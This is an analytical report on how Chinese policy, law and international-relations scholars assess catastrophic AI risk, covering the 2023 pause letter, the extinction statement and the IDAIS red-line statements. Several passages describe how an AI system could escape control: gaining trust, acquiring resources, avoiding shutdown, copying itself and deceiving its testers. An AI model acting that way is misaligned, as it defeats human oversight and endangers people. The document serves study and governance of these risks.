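# How Chinese governance and international-relations scholars assess catastrophic AI risk

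## The scholars, their institutions and the terms they use

Since 2023 Chinese scholars of public policy, law and international relations have taken public positions on whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or threaten human survival. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, date the same worry among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s or earlier. The policy, law and international-relations scholars asked other questions, about who should set rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), whether China should endorse warnings that began in the West, and how much of the danger is real.

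Chinese scholars' views of catastrophic AI risk fall roughly into four positions. Some hold that the risk is real and urgent, and want international rules now. Others accept that it is real but think it remote, and rank it below the harms AI already causes. A third group sees talk of extinction as a tool of power that American firms and officials use to bend the rules in their own favour. A fourth does not see superintelligence (超级智能) as a serious prospect, meaning a system that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The positions overlap, since a scholar can think both that the danger is real and that Washington exploits it.

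### People and institutions

A governance scholar is an academic or think-tank researcher in public policy, law, ethics or international relations who writes on how states and companies should govern AI. The label excludes Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, although he signs many of the same statements. It only just includes Zeng Yi. The names that matter most are these:

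- Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is dean of its Schwarzman College, heads its Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has made AI ethics and governance a large part of his work, and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).
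- Gao Qiqi is a Shanghai political scientist who writes on what AI does to the state and to world politics.
- Yao Xu, at Fudan University in Shanghai, works on the international governance of AI.
- Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at CISS, is the author of *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), which presents AI risk as something that states and companies construct.

Tsinghua University is the main centre for this research. Singer and colleagues noticed that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that has represented China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes since February 2025, gives a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Researchers at Fudan University's Development Institute write on AI and the balance between the great powers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the state's research body for the natural sciences. Its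 counterpart for law, economics and politics is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where a team of legal scholars drafted a model AI law in 2023. There are also think tanks that answer to the state, some under the industry ministry and others working on foreign policy or national security.

A think tank's state affiliation does not determine its researchers' views. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in issue #24 that one large state-affiliated institute had accepted in a safety report that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) might slip out of control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon. Issue #23 reported that an expert at a leading national security think tank had warned that humans could lose control over AI.

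Sources disagree about how much scholars' views reach the leadership. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main conduits for policy ideas in China who often also advise senior Party figures. Geopolitechs is more skeptical in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, writing that scholars debate AI governance intensely, but officials have grown cautious and many of those debates seem to have little effect on policy. Both accounts can be right. A few well-connected people secured the creation of CnAISDA, but it does not test Chinese models or impose binding rules on the companies that make them.

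### Catastrophe, extinction and control

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk (生存性风险) is the narrower and more severe possibility of human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. People in the same meeting do not always use the two terms this way. Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and each side writes its own glossary to avoid misunderstanding. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two teams put forward 20 risk terms and exchanged definitions of nine at a session in Munich in February 2025.

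Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines a catastrophic event as one that permanently harms at least 20% of a nation's population, or makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. An existential event meets the same thresholds for the whole world. The population threshold for catastrophe is therefore about 280 million people in China and about 80,000 in Iceland. An existential event in this sense could leave four-fifths of humanity unharmed, which is far short of extinction. A Chinese scholar who hears "existential risk" from an American delegate and translates it as 生存性风险 may be agreeing to something milder than the Chinese term suggests.

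Loss of control (失控) is a less settled term. In its strict sense, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Li Qiang, a military-law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, reported that Chinese writing on AI contained no definition of it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) gives the one Li then proposed: either the system does not run according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, the definition covers a customer-service bot that pursues the wrong target even if its owner can still switch it off. Li also includes terrorists who learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which English-language writers would usually classify as misuse.

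The most extreme scenario is one that Li takes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2025. In it, an AI system makes a sudden leap in intelligence, gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. Writers often say such a leap would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with less and less human involvement. If capabilities increase very rapidly as a result, this is called an intelligence explosion (智能爆发).

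In an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, Xue said that misuse and loss of control had both already begun to emerge (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). Because the word is so broad, this claim is alarming under the strict definition but almost a commonplace under the first half of Li's.

Li also borrows two tests that courts use in international law to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps plan its operations. It has "effective control" only if it ordered the particular act. Similarly, a company that trains an AI agent and sets its tasks might have overall control of the agent but lack effective control over an act nobody ordered.

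### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, protection against threats. Context usually shows which a writer means, but in writing about AI it often does not. For instance, Xiao Qian of CISS contributed an essay to the collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. The essay's title is literally "AI *anquan*: a topic of cooperation that China–US relations should not neglect". If *anquan* means "safety" here, Xiao is asking two rivals to work together against accidents and runaway systems. If it means "security", Xiao is asking them to cooperate against threats, which is a much stranger request because each government counts the other among the main ones. The English edition, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, uses "AI Safety". Some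 translators keep both meanings. *AI Safety in China #20*, for example, translates an official slogan as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this ambiguity has misled Western researchers into seeing agreement where there is little. Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. Developers must test their chatbots against a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a pledge on AI *anquan* three months earlier contributed to the standards.

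This is good evidence of what regulators demand of companies, but weaker evidence of what scholars mean, since they may use the term differently. The words around *anquan* are a better guide. It suggests catastrophe when it appears next to 失控 (loss of control) or human survival, and protection of the state when it appears next to ideology or social stability.

Scholars also borrow terms from economics and politics. A global public good is a benefit that no country can keep from others and that one country can use without leaving less for the rest. Xue led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that describes AI safety as a global public good. "Community with a shared future for mankind" is the Chinese leadership's phrase for a world order based on common interests. Many scholars use it to frame global risks, and readers can infer little from it about how serious an author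 thinks a particular risk is.

### How to read a public position

Zeng signed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023. He thereby endorsed making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand could sign it, and so could someone who expects disaster within the decade.

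Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western experts that began in October 2023, commit themselves more closely to their statements because they draft them together before signing. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes this process for the London meeting of April 2026. Some of the statements name red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must never show or be given. Co-authors of a paper are responsible for all of its text. In a *Science* article in May 2024, Xue and 24 co-authors warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. A week later his school at Tsinghua posted a full Chinese translation under the headline *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024).

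Scholars who publish a journal article commit themselves to its argument. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025) warn against modelling the control of AI on the control of nuclear technology. In *超越二元论*, Qi (2025) sorts AI risks by how severe and how identifiable they are. Su, Jia and Qi all thank anonymous reviewers and add the customary formula 文责自负, meaning that they take sole responsibility for the text. But the themes of research grants influence what scholars write about. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) present American military AI as a danger to strategic stability. Their work came out of a Shanghai research project on AI in American nuclear forces, so their choice of danger does not show that they have weighed the others and found them small.

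Newspaper columns are short and need one clear thesis, so they tend to leave out qualifications. Readership also matters, because both pieces are written mainly for foreign readers. Dong's column *Fears over AI dangers are hindering the chance to create a better future* (2023) ran in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, and the essay on constructed risk ran in *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper.

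Interviews in Party newspapers contain both ritual statements and freer ones. Xue's interviewer kept returning to Xi Jinping's proposals, and Xue's praise for Xi's foresight is not evidence of his own view of AI. Earlier in the interview, when asked whether China's approach was meant to anticipate problems or respond to them, he sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and disruption of society, and called loss of control "the most concerning one". This ranking is stronger evidence of his view because nobody had asked him for it.

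Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him. In spring 2026 he and Xue joined a discussion of AI risk on Capitol Hill convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, which Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* covers. Such audiences welcome alarm, and a Chinese speaker also represents China, which gains from looking responsible. MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, has its own reasons to collect the most worried quotations. These statements can be checked against what the same person says in Chinese at home.

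The newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language speeches to domestic audiences that nobody promoted in English, and concludes that the scientists are unlikely to be putting on a show for foreigners. It covers three computer scientists chosen because they were outspoken, so it cannot show how common such talk is. Its account of the limits on speech applies to scholars too. Prudent people do not contradict Party guidelines, and a prominent figure may repeat a message on instruction. Where the leadership has not made up its mind, experts have considerable room, so what they choose to say is some guide to what they think. Logogram also suspects that a few speak about AI safety mainly to be counted among the world's far-sighted experts, especially when their interest is recent and thin.

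A scholar's statement counts for more when it goes beyond official policy than when it repeats it. The date also matters, because a view that was daring in 2023 may be routine once officials have adopted it.

It is harder to infer scholars' views from their silence. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, of an American defence think tank, told a Congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on" in China about the risks of AI, but there was one, in Chinese. A scholar may say nothing out of indifference, but also because the subject lies outside a grant, because the political moment favours growth, or because the advice went to officials in a report that will not be published. Outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart. Scholars may also have ties to an organisation that does not list them. Fu does not appear on CnAISDA's website, yet Singer and colleagues judge her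 closely connected to it, partly because she discussed its launch in a newspaper column. Searches of the published literature can also miss scholars, since one who writes only of 失控 (loss of control) will not turn up under 生存性风险 (existential risk).

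## 2023: Chinese reactions to the pause letter and the extinction statement

In spring 2023, two American nonprofits published short warnings about AI, roughly ten weeks apart, and invited people worldwide to sign them. Chinese scholars had to decide whether to sign and, if a journalist asked, explain their decision.

### What the signatories endorsed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March but reported in the press a week later, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside auditors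 would check compliance. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that it did not want a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

The institute gave several reasons for the halt, so someone who cared only about propaganda could sign in good conscience. It asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and in the same paragraph whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

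The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May, calling in one sentence for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. The Center explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted everyone to know how many experts shared the concern. Signing the pause letter showed support for a particular policy, for whatever reasons the signatory had, whereas the extinction statement named no policy.

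### Who signed in China

Zeng Yi signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The best account of the letter's other Chinese signatories is the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, based on interviews with several of them in mainland China and Hong Kong. They included Chen Yongli, who founded a start-up that connects household and industrial devices, and Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong. Their reasons varied widely. A signatory named Cai thought AI would outgrow people in only a couple of years. Another, named Zhang, expected job losses and wanted the big companies to coordinate their work, but said he did not agree with everything in the letter. Ngan talked mostly about homework and assessment, since his university had asked students not to use ChatGPT for a semester.

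None of the people the newspaper quoted was a scholar of policy, law or international relations. Such scholars may still have signed the letter, which now has more than 31,000 signatures that nobody has sorted by profession and country.

The extinction statement has a shorter list of signatories than the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety published each person's position. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted more than 370 signatories on 31 May and named three Chinese ones: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng. An archived copy of the list from the same day includes three more people with positions in the mainland or Hong Kong, and a later version adds others.

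| Signatory | Post given on the list | Field | On the list by 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua | Computer science | Yes |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | Computer science | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI research, ethics and governance | Yes |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia | AI safety organisation | Yes |
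| Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen | Professor, Hong Kong Baptist University | Philosophy | Yes |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | Philosophy | Yes |
| Zhang Jianyi | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Filed under "AI Scientists" | No |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | China president, HTC | Business | No |

The later printing also includes researchers from two Chinese companies, SenseTime and ByteDance, but does not give the countries where they work. The Center for AI Safety listed Zeng under "AI Scientists", so by its classification the names above include no mainland scholar of public policy, law or international relations. The two Hong Kong philosophers come closest, and Pietarinen lists an AI ethics laboratory as part of his post.

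The archived list of signatories to the extinction statement includes several scholars of law and politics at American universities, among them the Harvard law professors Martha Minow and Gabriella Blum and the political scientists Robert Trager and Margaret Levi. The list does not show why their mainland Chinese counterparts were largely absent. They may have doubted the claim, thought it unwise to sign an American text, or never received an invitation. Nearly all the Chinese signatories built AI or ran companies, so Western readers who took them to represent China's policy experts were mistaken.

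### Arguments about the pause

On 12 May 2023, Zeng told Shen Qiusha of *Wenhui Bao*, a Shanghai daily, why he had signed the pause letter. He said that large models develop so fast that a potential risk can become an actual one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build them while few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause was worth trying but not long enough to think the risks through and guard against them (我觉得这是不够的, "I think that is not enough"). He ranked AI alongside climate change and thought it might be more urgent.

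In the interview, Zeng warned of fabricated information that destroys trust, and of people handing decisions to tools that cannot bear responsibility for them. A pause in training was poorly suited to preventing these harms, because both come from models already in use, which the Future of Life Institute had said it would leave alone. A pause could only have prevented harm from stronger successors, and Zeng said little about those. He also denied that ChatGPT was intelligent in any proper sense, calling it 看似智能的信息处理, "seemingly intelligent information processing", with no concept of "I". He signed because he thought the industry was moving too fast, and he did not think the models of 2023 were anywhere near human minds.

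Shen's own reading of the letter was odder. Writing in *Wenhui Bao*, Shen translated the institute's questions about minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation, but said in the next sentence that the signatories were not worried about AI overtaking human intelligence. According to Shen, they feared instead that it would dissolve the meaning of human existence and break down human relationships.

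The most common objection was that a pause was impractical. On 7 April Tsinghua CISS said that it would be very hard to persuade the wider technology world to stop, and that the chance of pushing governments into quick action was 很小, "very small". This comment introduced a bilingual column that teaches vocabulary from the foreign press, so it is weaker evidence of scholarly opinion than the centre's name suggests. Zeng's own team heard the same objection when it surveyed 566 people, who split roughly equally into supporters, opponents and people who doubted the appeal would have any effect. The team's report, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), records one view that the appeal was "just a show" and another that nobody could truly stop.

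This forecast was right. No major laboratory paused, and a year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, still described the race as out of control. But the fact that companies would probably refuse to pause did not mean that they should, and the institute had asked governments to step in if they did. Verifying a pause between countries was harder. Training a system beyond GPT-4 took so much computing power that a government could have monitored the few places on its own territory able to do it. But no agreement in 2023 allowed one country to inspect data centres in another, so neither Beijing nor Washington could have confirmed that the other had stopped.

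A column from the University of Hong Kong's business school, *人工智能管制亟需全球合作* ("AI regulation urgently needs global cooperation"), cites the pause letter and explains why companies would not stop by themselves. It describes the market as a prisoner's dilemma. Even if every company would prefer that all pause rather than all race, each does better by continuing, because it pulls ahead if the others pause and avoids falling behind if they race. Everyone therefore continues, and all end up worse off than if they had all paused. A government can change this by penalizing companies that continue.

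Governments have conflicting interests too, so the authors think separate national rules cannot be enough. They compare the problem to the environmental problem of some decades ago, and recommend that states start with principles nobody disputes and take more time over the rest. They also warn that excessive restrictions could stifle innovation, and report that critics complain that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries adopted in 2021, has no legal force.

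The argument assumes that a company gains something by continuing alone. A company that expected a runaway superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers, would see no gain in that. It would gladly stop if it could be sure that the others had stopped too, so it would need proof that they had stopped more than punishment for those that hadn't. Whether a pause was possible therefore depended partly on whether the people who ran companies and states believed in the catastrophe. In spring 2023 most of them behaved as if they did not. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, warned of losing control of advanced AI in a speech on 26 May, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* the speech was largely about the benefits of AI.

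Liang Zheng, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, argued for ordinary regulation in the same issue of *Wenhui Bao*. He began with the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and once it does, it is often too late or too expensive to act. He said people had always resolved this dilemma by adapting the rules over time. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars were sold in large numbers, and more than a century after the car was invented, engineers were still adding "patches" such as airbags. Liang conceded that AI seemed different in one respect, that "the speed is too fast" (速度太快了). He remained fairly optimistic and thought governments had reacted in good time.

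Liang cited as evidence the draft rules on generative AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China had published on 11 April. He said they required developers to use reliable data and to tell people when AI had produced something, and held whoever was responsible for harm accountable. He wanted regulators to add grades of risk, with tight control in dangerous fields and a simple label for AI used in office work and entertainment.

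This is a sound position on fraud, false news and faulty advice, and it asks more of companies than a six-month pause would have. It is much weaker against loss of control, the danger that most worried some signatories. Engineers made cars safer by learning from crashes that each killed a few people, but there might be no second attempt after a loss of control. The draft rules also covered services, whereas the Future of Life Institute wanted to pause training. A company that trained a dangerous model but kept it in its own laboratory would have broken the letter's terms without offering any service to regulate. Liang's dilemma can even support the signatories, since a regulator who expects later action to come too late has a reason to act early.

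Liang was also calm because he thought the models were not very intelligent. He said that if intelligence were a sphere, the Go program AlphaGo would be the point of a needle and large models only the outermost layer, far from the core. This may have been a fair description of the systems of 2023, but the letter was about their successors, and a system can do great damage without resembling a human mind.

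Neither Liang nor Tsinghua CISS discussed who would gain from a pause, a question one might expect scholars of international relations to ask. It is also missing from the reasons that Zeng's team reported, although the team does note a complaint that large models are dangerous as a tool of competition between nations. The evidence from 2023 on who would gain was mixed. As late as January 2024, Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reported as progress that China's top models had overtaken GPT-3.5, the generation before GPT-4. A ceiling at GPT-4 would have left Chinese developers free to do almost everything they were then able to do, and six months would have helped them close the gap.

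The letter's proposals for lasting rules could have had the opposite effect. The leading laboratories, most of them American, would have helped to write the safety protocols, and regulators would have tracked large stocks of computing power. Such rules tend to favor whoever is ahead when they are written, so a Chinese strategist could have welcomed the pause but distrusted the rules that were to follow it. In their replies, Zeng, Liang and the Hong Kong authors do not raise the suspicion that Western warnings serve Western companies, which several Chinese scholars later made their main point.

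### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

Zeng had already signed the pause letter and the extinction statement when he briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 18 July 2023. On long-term risk, he argued that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades, according to the remarks MIRI reprints.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes a 2023 passage in which he suggests that a future superintelligence may see people as people now see ants. He asks why it should be kind to people if they cannot treat other forms of life with kindness, and concludes that humans are the main obstacle to living together. In the *Wenhui Bao* interview he had said that a system without a self cannot tell itself from others, and so cannot put itself in another's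 place or feel empathy. Together, these remarks suggest that a more powerful system of the present kind would have no empathy of its own and would learn little empathy from human behaviour.

The ant comparison does not show that a superintelligence would harm anyone. People have no particular reason to protect ants, but most ants live undisturbed until somebody wants to build on their nest, and some people go to great trouble to save species that are of no use to them. Zeng needs a further premise, that a superintelligence would want things that people also need. MIRI quotes a March 2024 interview in which he mentions competition for resources, but as something "many people believe".

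Engineers would object that a machine needs no reasons if its makers build concern for people into its goals. Zeng replies that there may not be enough time to do this. At the Capitol Hill discussion in April 2026, he said that nobody has a practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. If developing one takes decades and the machine is built sooner, it will lack the goals that were supposed to restrain it. This is the strongest part of his case because it holds even if the machine is not hostile, as long as its makers are unprepared.

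His claim that AI could cause extinction in the short term is harder to defend, because two months earlier he had called existing models tools that only seemed intelligent. Such tools could contribute to a catastrophe if people misused them or trusted them with decisions they could not make, but the danger would then come from human conduct, and the argument about superintelligence would not help explain it.

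China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, partly agreed with Zeng at the same meeting in July 2023. He said that the world must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse", prevent risks beyond human control, and make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". His warning, at least as MIRI quotes it, does not mention extinction. *Global Times*, a Party newspaper with a large foreign readership, published Zeng's speech the next day, which means that its editors saw no harm in letting a Chinese scientist warn of extinction when the ambassador had not.

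### The October initiative and Bletchley

On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which the government asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Two weeks later China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI Safety Summit. The signatories accepted that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as Wasil and Durgin quote it. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, repeated the call for human control at the opening session, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. He also asked for a larger voice for developing countries.

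A mainland scholar who wrote about loss of control after that was expanding on a phrase the president had used. In March the same scholar would have been siding with Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter. The change made it safer for people who had kept quiet to discuss the subject, but it also made their statements harder to interpret. When Liang told *Wenhui Bao* in May that AI must always remain a tool, he was giving his own opinion, but by December a similar sentence might have been only politeness. Three weeks after Bletchley, *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance* (2023), in *Global Times*, collected expert praise for the initiative, but such praise gives little idea of how worried the experts were.

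Neither document gave similar protection to the word "extinction", yet two governance scholars endorsed a warning that used it that autumn. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi wrote with 22 others, warns of the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity". Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were the other Chinese co-authors. Xue and Gao also sat on an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which sent Wu to Bletchley, so they were hardly outsiders testing what the state would tolerate.

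Two dozen authors in several countries do not agree on a text in a few days, so Xue and Gao had very likely accepted the wording before Xi spoke, and their decision should not be credited to the initiative. Zeng had been speaking of extinction since the spring and later joined the leadership of CnAISDA, so the warning does not seem to have harmed his career. The official texts probably did more to reassure cautious people and their institutions than to loosen a prohibition. Singer and colleagues count the presence of senior Chinese experts at Bletchley among the steps that led to CnAISDA. The non-governmental Chinese participants whom Concordia AI names came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI itself, and none came from a school of public policy.

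The change is easier to see at conferences inside China. On 29 October, eleven days after Xi's announcement, Concordia AI released a Chinese-language report on the risks of frontier models at an event of the Boao Forum, a large annual gathering of officials and business leaders. Ji Weidong, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presided. On 9 December, the governance conference that Tsinghua organised with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held a separate session on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement in May, chaired the session.

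## 2023 to 2026: statements on red lines signed with Western scientists

In October 2023, while governments prepared for the Bletchley summit, scientists and policy experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the meeting: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and has published a joint statement in English and Chinese each time.

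### Oxford, October 2023

The Oxford participants wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would check the developers, who would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The participants also called for "clear red lines" but did not name any. Their statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded.

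The participants were more specific about the penalty. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. That is feasible while a model runs only on its maker's servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies can be on thousands of private machines that no regulator can reach. The participants asked governments to work together to build the capacity for such shutdowns, but did not explain how it would work.

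Nineteen people signed the Oxford text, four of them from Chinese institutions. Of those four, only Zeng Yi writes much about governance. Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi signed a warning about extinction that same autumn but did not sign the Oxford text.

### Beijing, March 2024

Five months later the group named its red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

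- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part, a rule that also covers building other systems as capable as itself;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
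- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because a model that can fool its testers could pass a safety test while breaking the other rules. The rule on self-improvement requires human assistance as well as approval, so a laboratory would break it by authorising a model to train its successor unaided. Other rules depend on words such as "unduly" and "substantially", and a regulator could not enforce them until someone defined those words, for example by deciding how much help with a weapon is substantial.

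Under the enforcement plan, governments would register large training runs, and a country's access to world markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met a global standard. Chinese products could therefore have lost access to foreign markets if auditors found China's regulation too weak. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, announced the previous October, contained no such mechanism and objected to barriers that hold back other countries' AI. Xue Lan and Fu Ying, both signing an IDAIS statement for the first time, went well beyond official policy, as did Zeng.

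Thirteen of the 24 signatories worked for Chinese organisations, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI, which builds large models, and the head of research at ByteDance. On the second day the scientists took the red lines to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS, the organiser, reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the meeting was a courteous one, and IDAIS does not say in its account whether any official agreed to a particular line.

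### The *Science* paper, May 2024

On 20 May 2024 *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a revised version of the paper that Xue and Gao had co-authored the previous autumn. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao were again its Chinese co-authors.

Its argument about loss of control begins with companies moving from chatbots to systems that pursue goals on their own. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, so some will end up with goals nobody chose. Even without hostility to people, a system with an unwanted goal can serve that goal better by winning people's trust, acquiring money and computing power, and avoiding being switched off. If it also copies itself across many servers, human intervention may come too late. The co-authors kept the warning that this could end in humanity's marginalisation or extinction.

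The weakest step in the argument is from unwanted goals to successful escape. Escape requires a system that can plan over long periods and outwit the people watching it, which no system could do in 2024. The co-authors replied that companies were spending heavily to build this ability, while they estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

They repeated the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety and proposed regulation that takes effect automatically. Governments would set capability milestones in advance. Strict rules would apply as soon as a model reached one, and would relax if progress slowed. For exceptionally capable models, governments should be ready to license development, or halt it until protections existed. Developers would have to prove that their systems were safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do.

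The milestones mean that the rules take effect only when the danger is near, so a Chinese scholar who thinks loss of control is decades away can still accept them. The plan also resembles Xue's earlier work on 敏捷治理 ("agile governance"), in which regulators revise rules as a technology changes. The article does not show who wrote which passage, but the sections on institutions are closest to the fields of Xue and Gao, the only Chinese co-authors from public policy and political science. Tsinghua SPPM, Xue's school, promoted the article as 重磅 ("heavyweight") in its headline.

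### Venice, September 2024

In Venice the participants turned to the institutions needed to make red lines work. They asked states to treat AI safety as a global public good and to separate cooperation on it from competition over capabilities. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) has the full text in both languages.

They proposed "early-warning thresholds" below the red lines on the Beijing list, but added no new red lines. A warning threshold is a level of ability which suggests that a model may be close to a red line. For the rule against unauthorised self-copying, a threshold might be the point at which a model can, in a test, rent a server and install software on it without help. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. Developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince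 the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could then require independent experts to approve the case before training continued.

Verification had been an obstacle to a pause in 2023, so the participants proposed research funds for verification methods, including independent audits, software that records training, and mechanisms built into AI chips. In the longer run, these methods might let one state confirm another's declared training runs. An international body would coordinate registration and emergency plans.

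The Venice statement was more cautious in other respects. It called for safety funding to grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, whereas the Oxford and Beijing statements had called for a third. It warned of catastrophe for all of humanity but did not use the word "existential".

Xue, Fu and Zeng signed again. According to the same Tsinghua notice, all three joined the discussion remotely, so they probably had less influence on the text than the people who attended the three days in person.

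### Shanghai, July 2025

The Shanghai meeting was about AI systems that deceive people. The participants said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) interprets this as a sign of greater urgency, because earlier IDAIS statements had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so this is an insider's interpretation.

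The signatories made three demands. Developers should test their models thoroughly and keep monitoring them after release. Governments should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to set standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that safety doesn't depend on later repairs.

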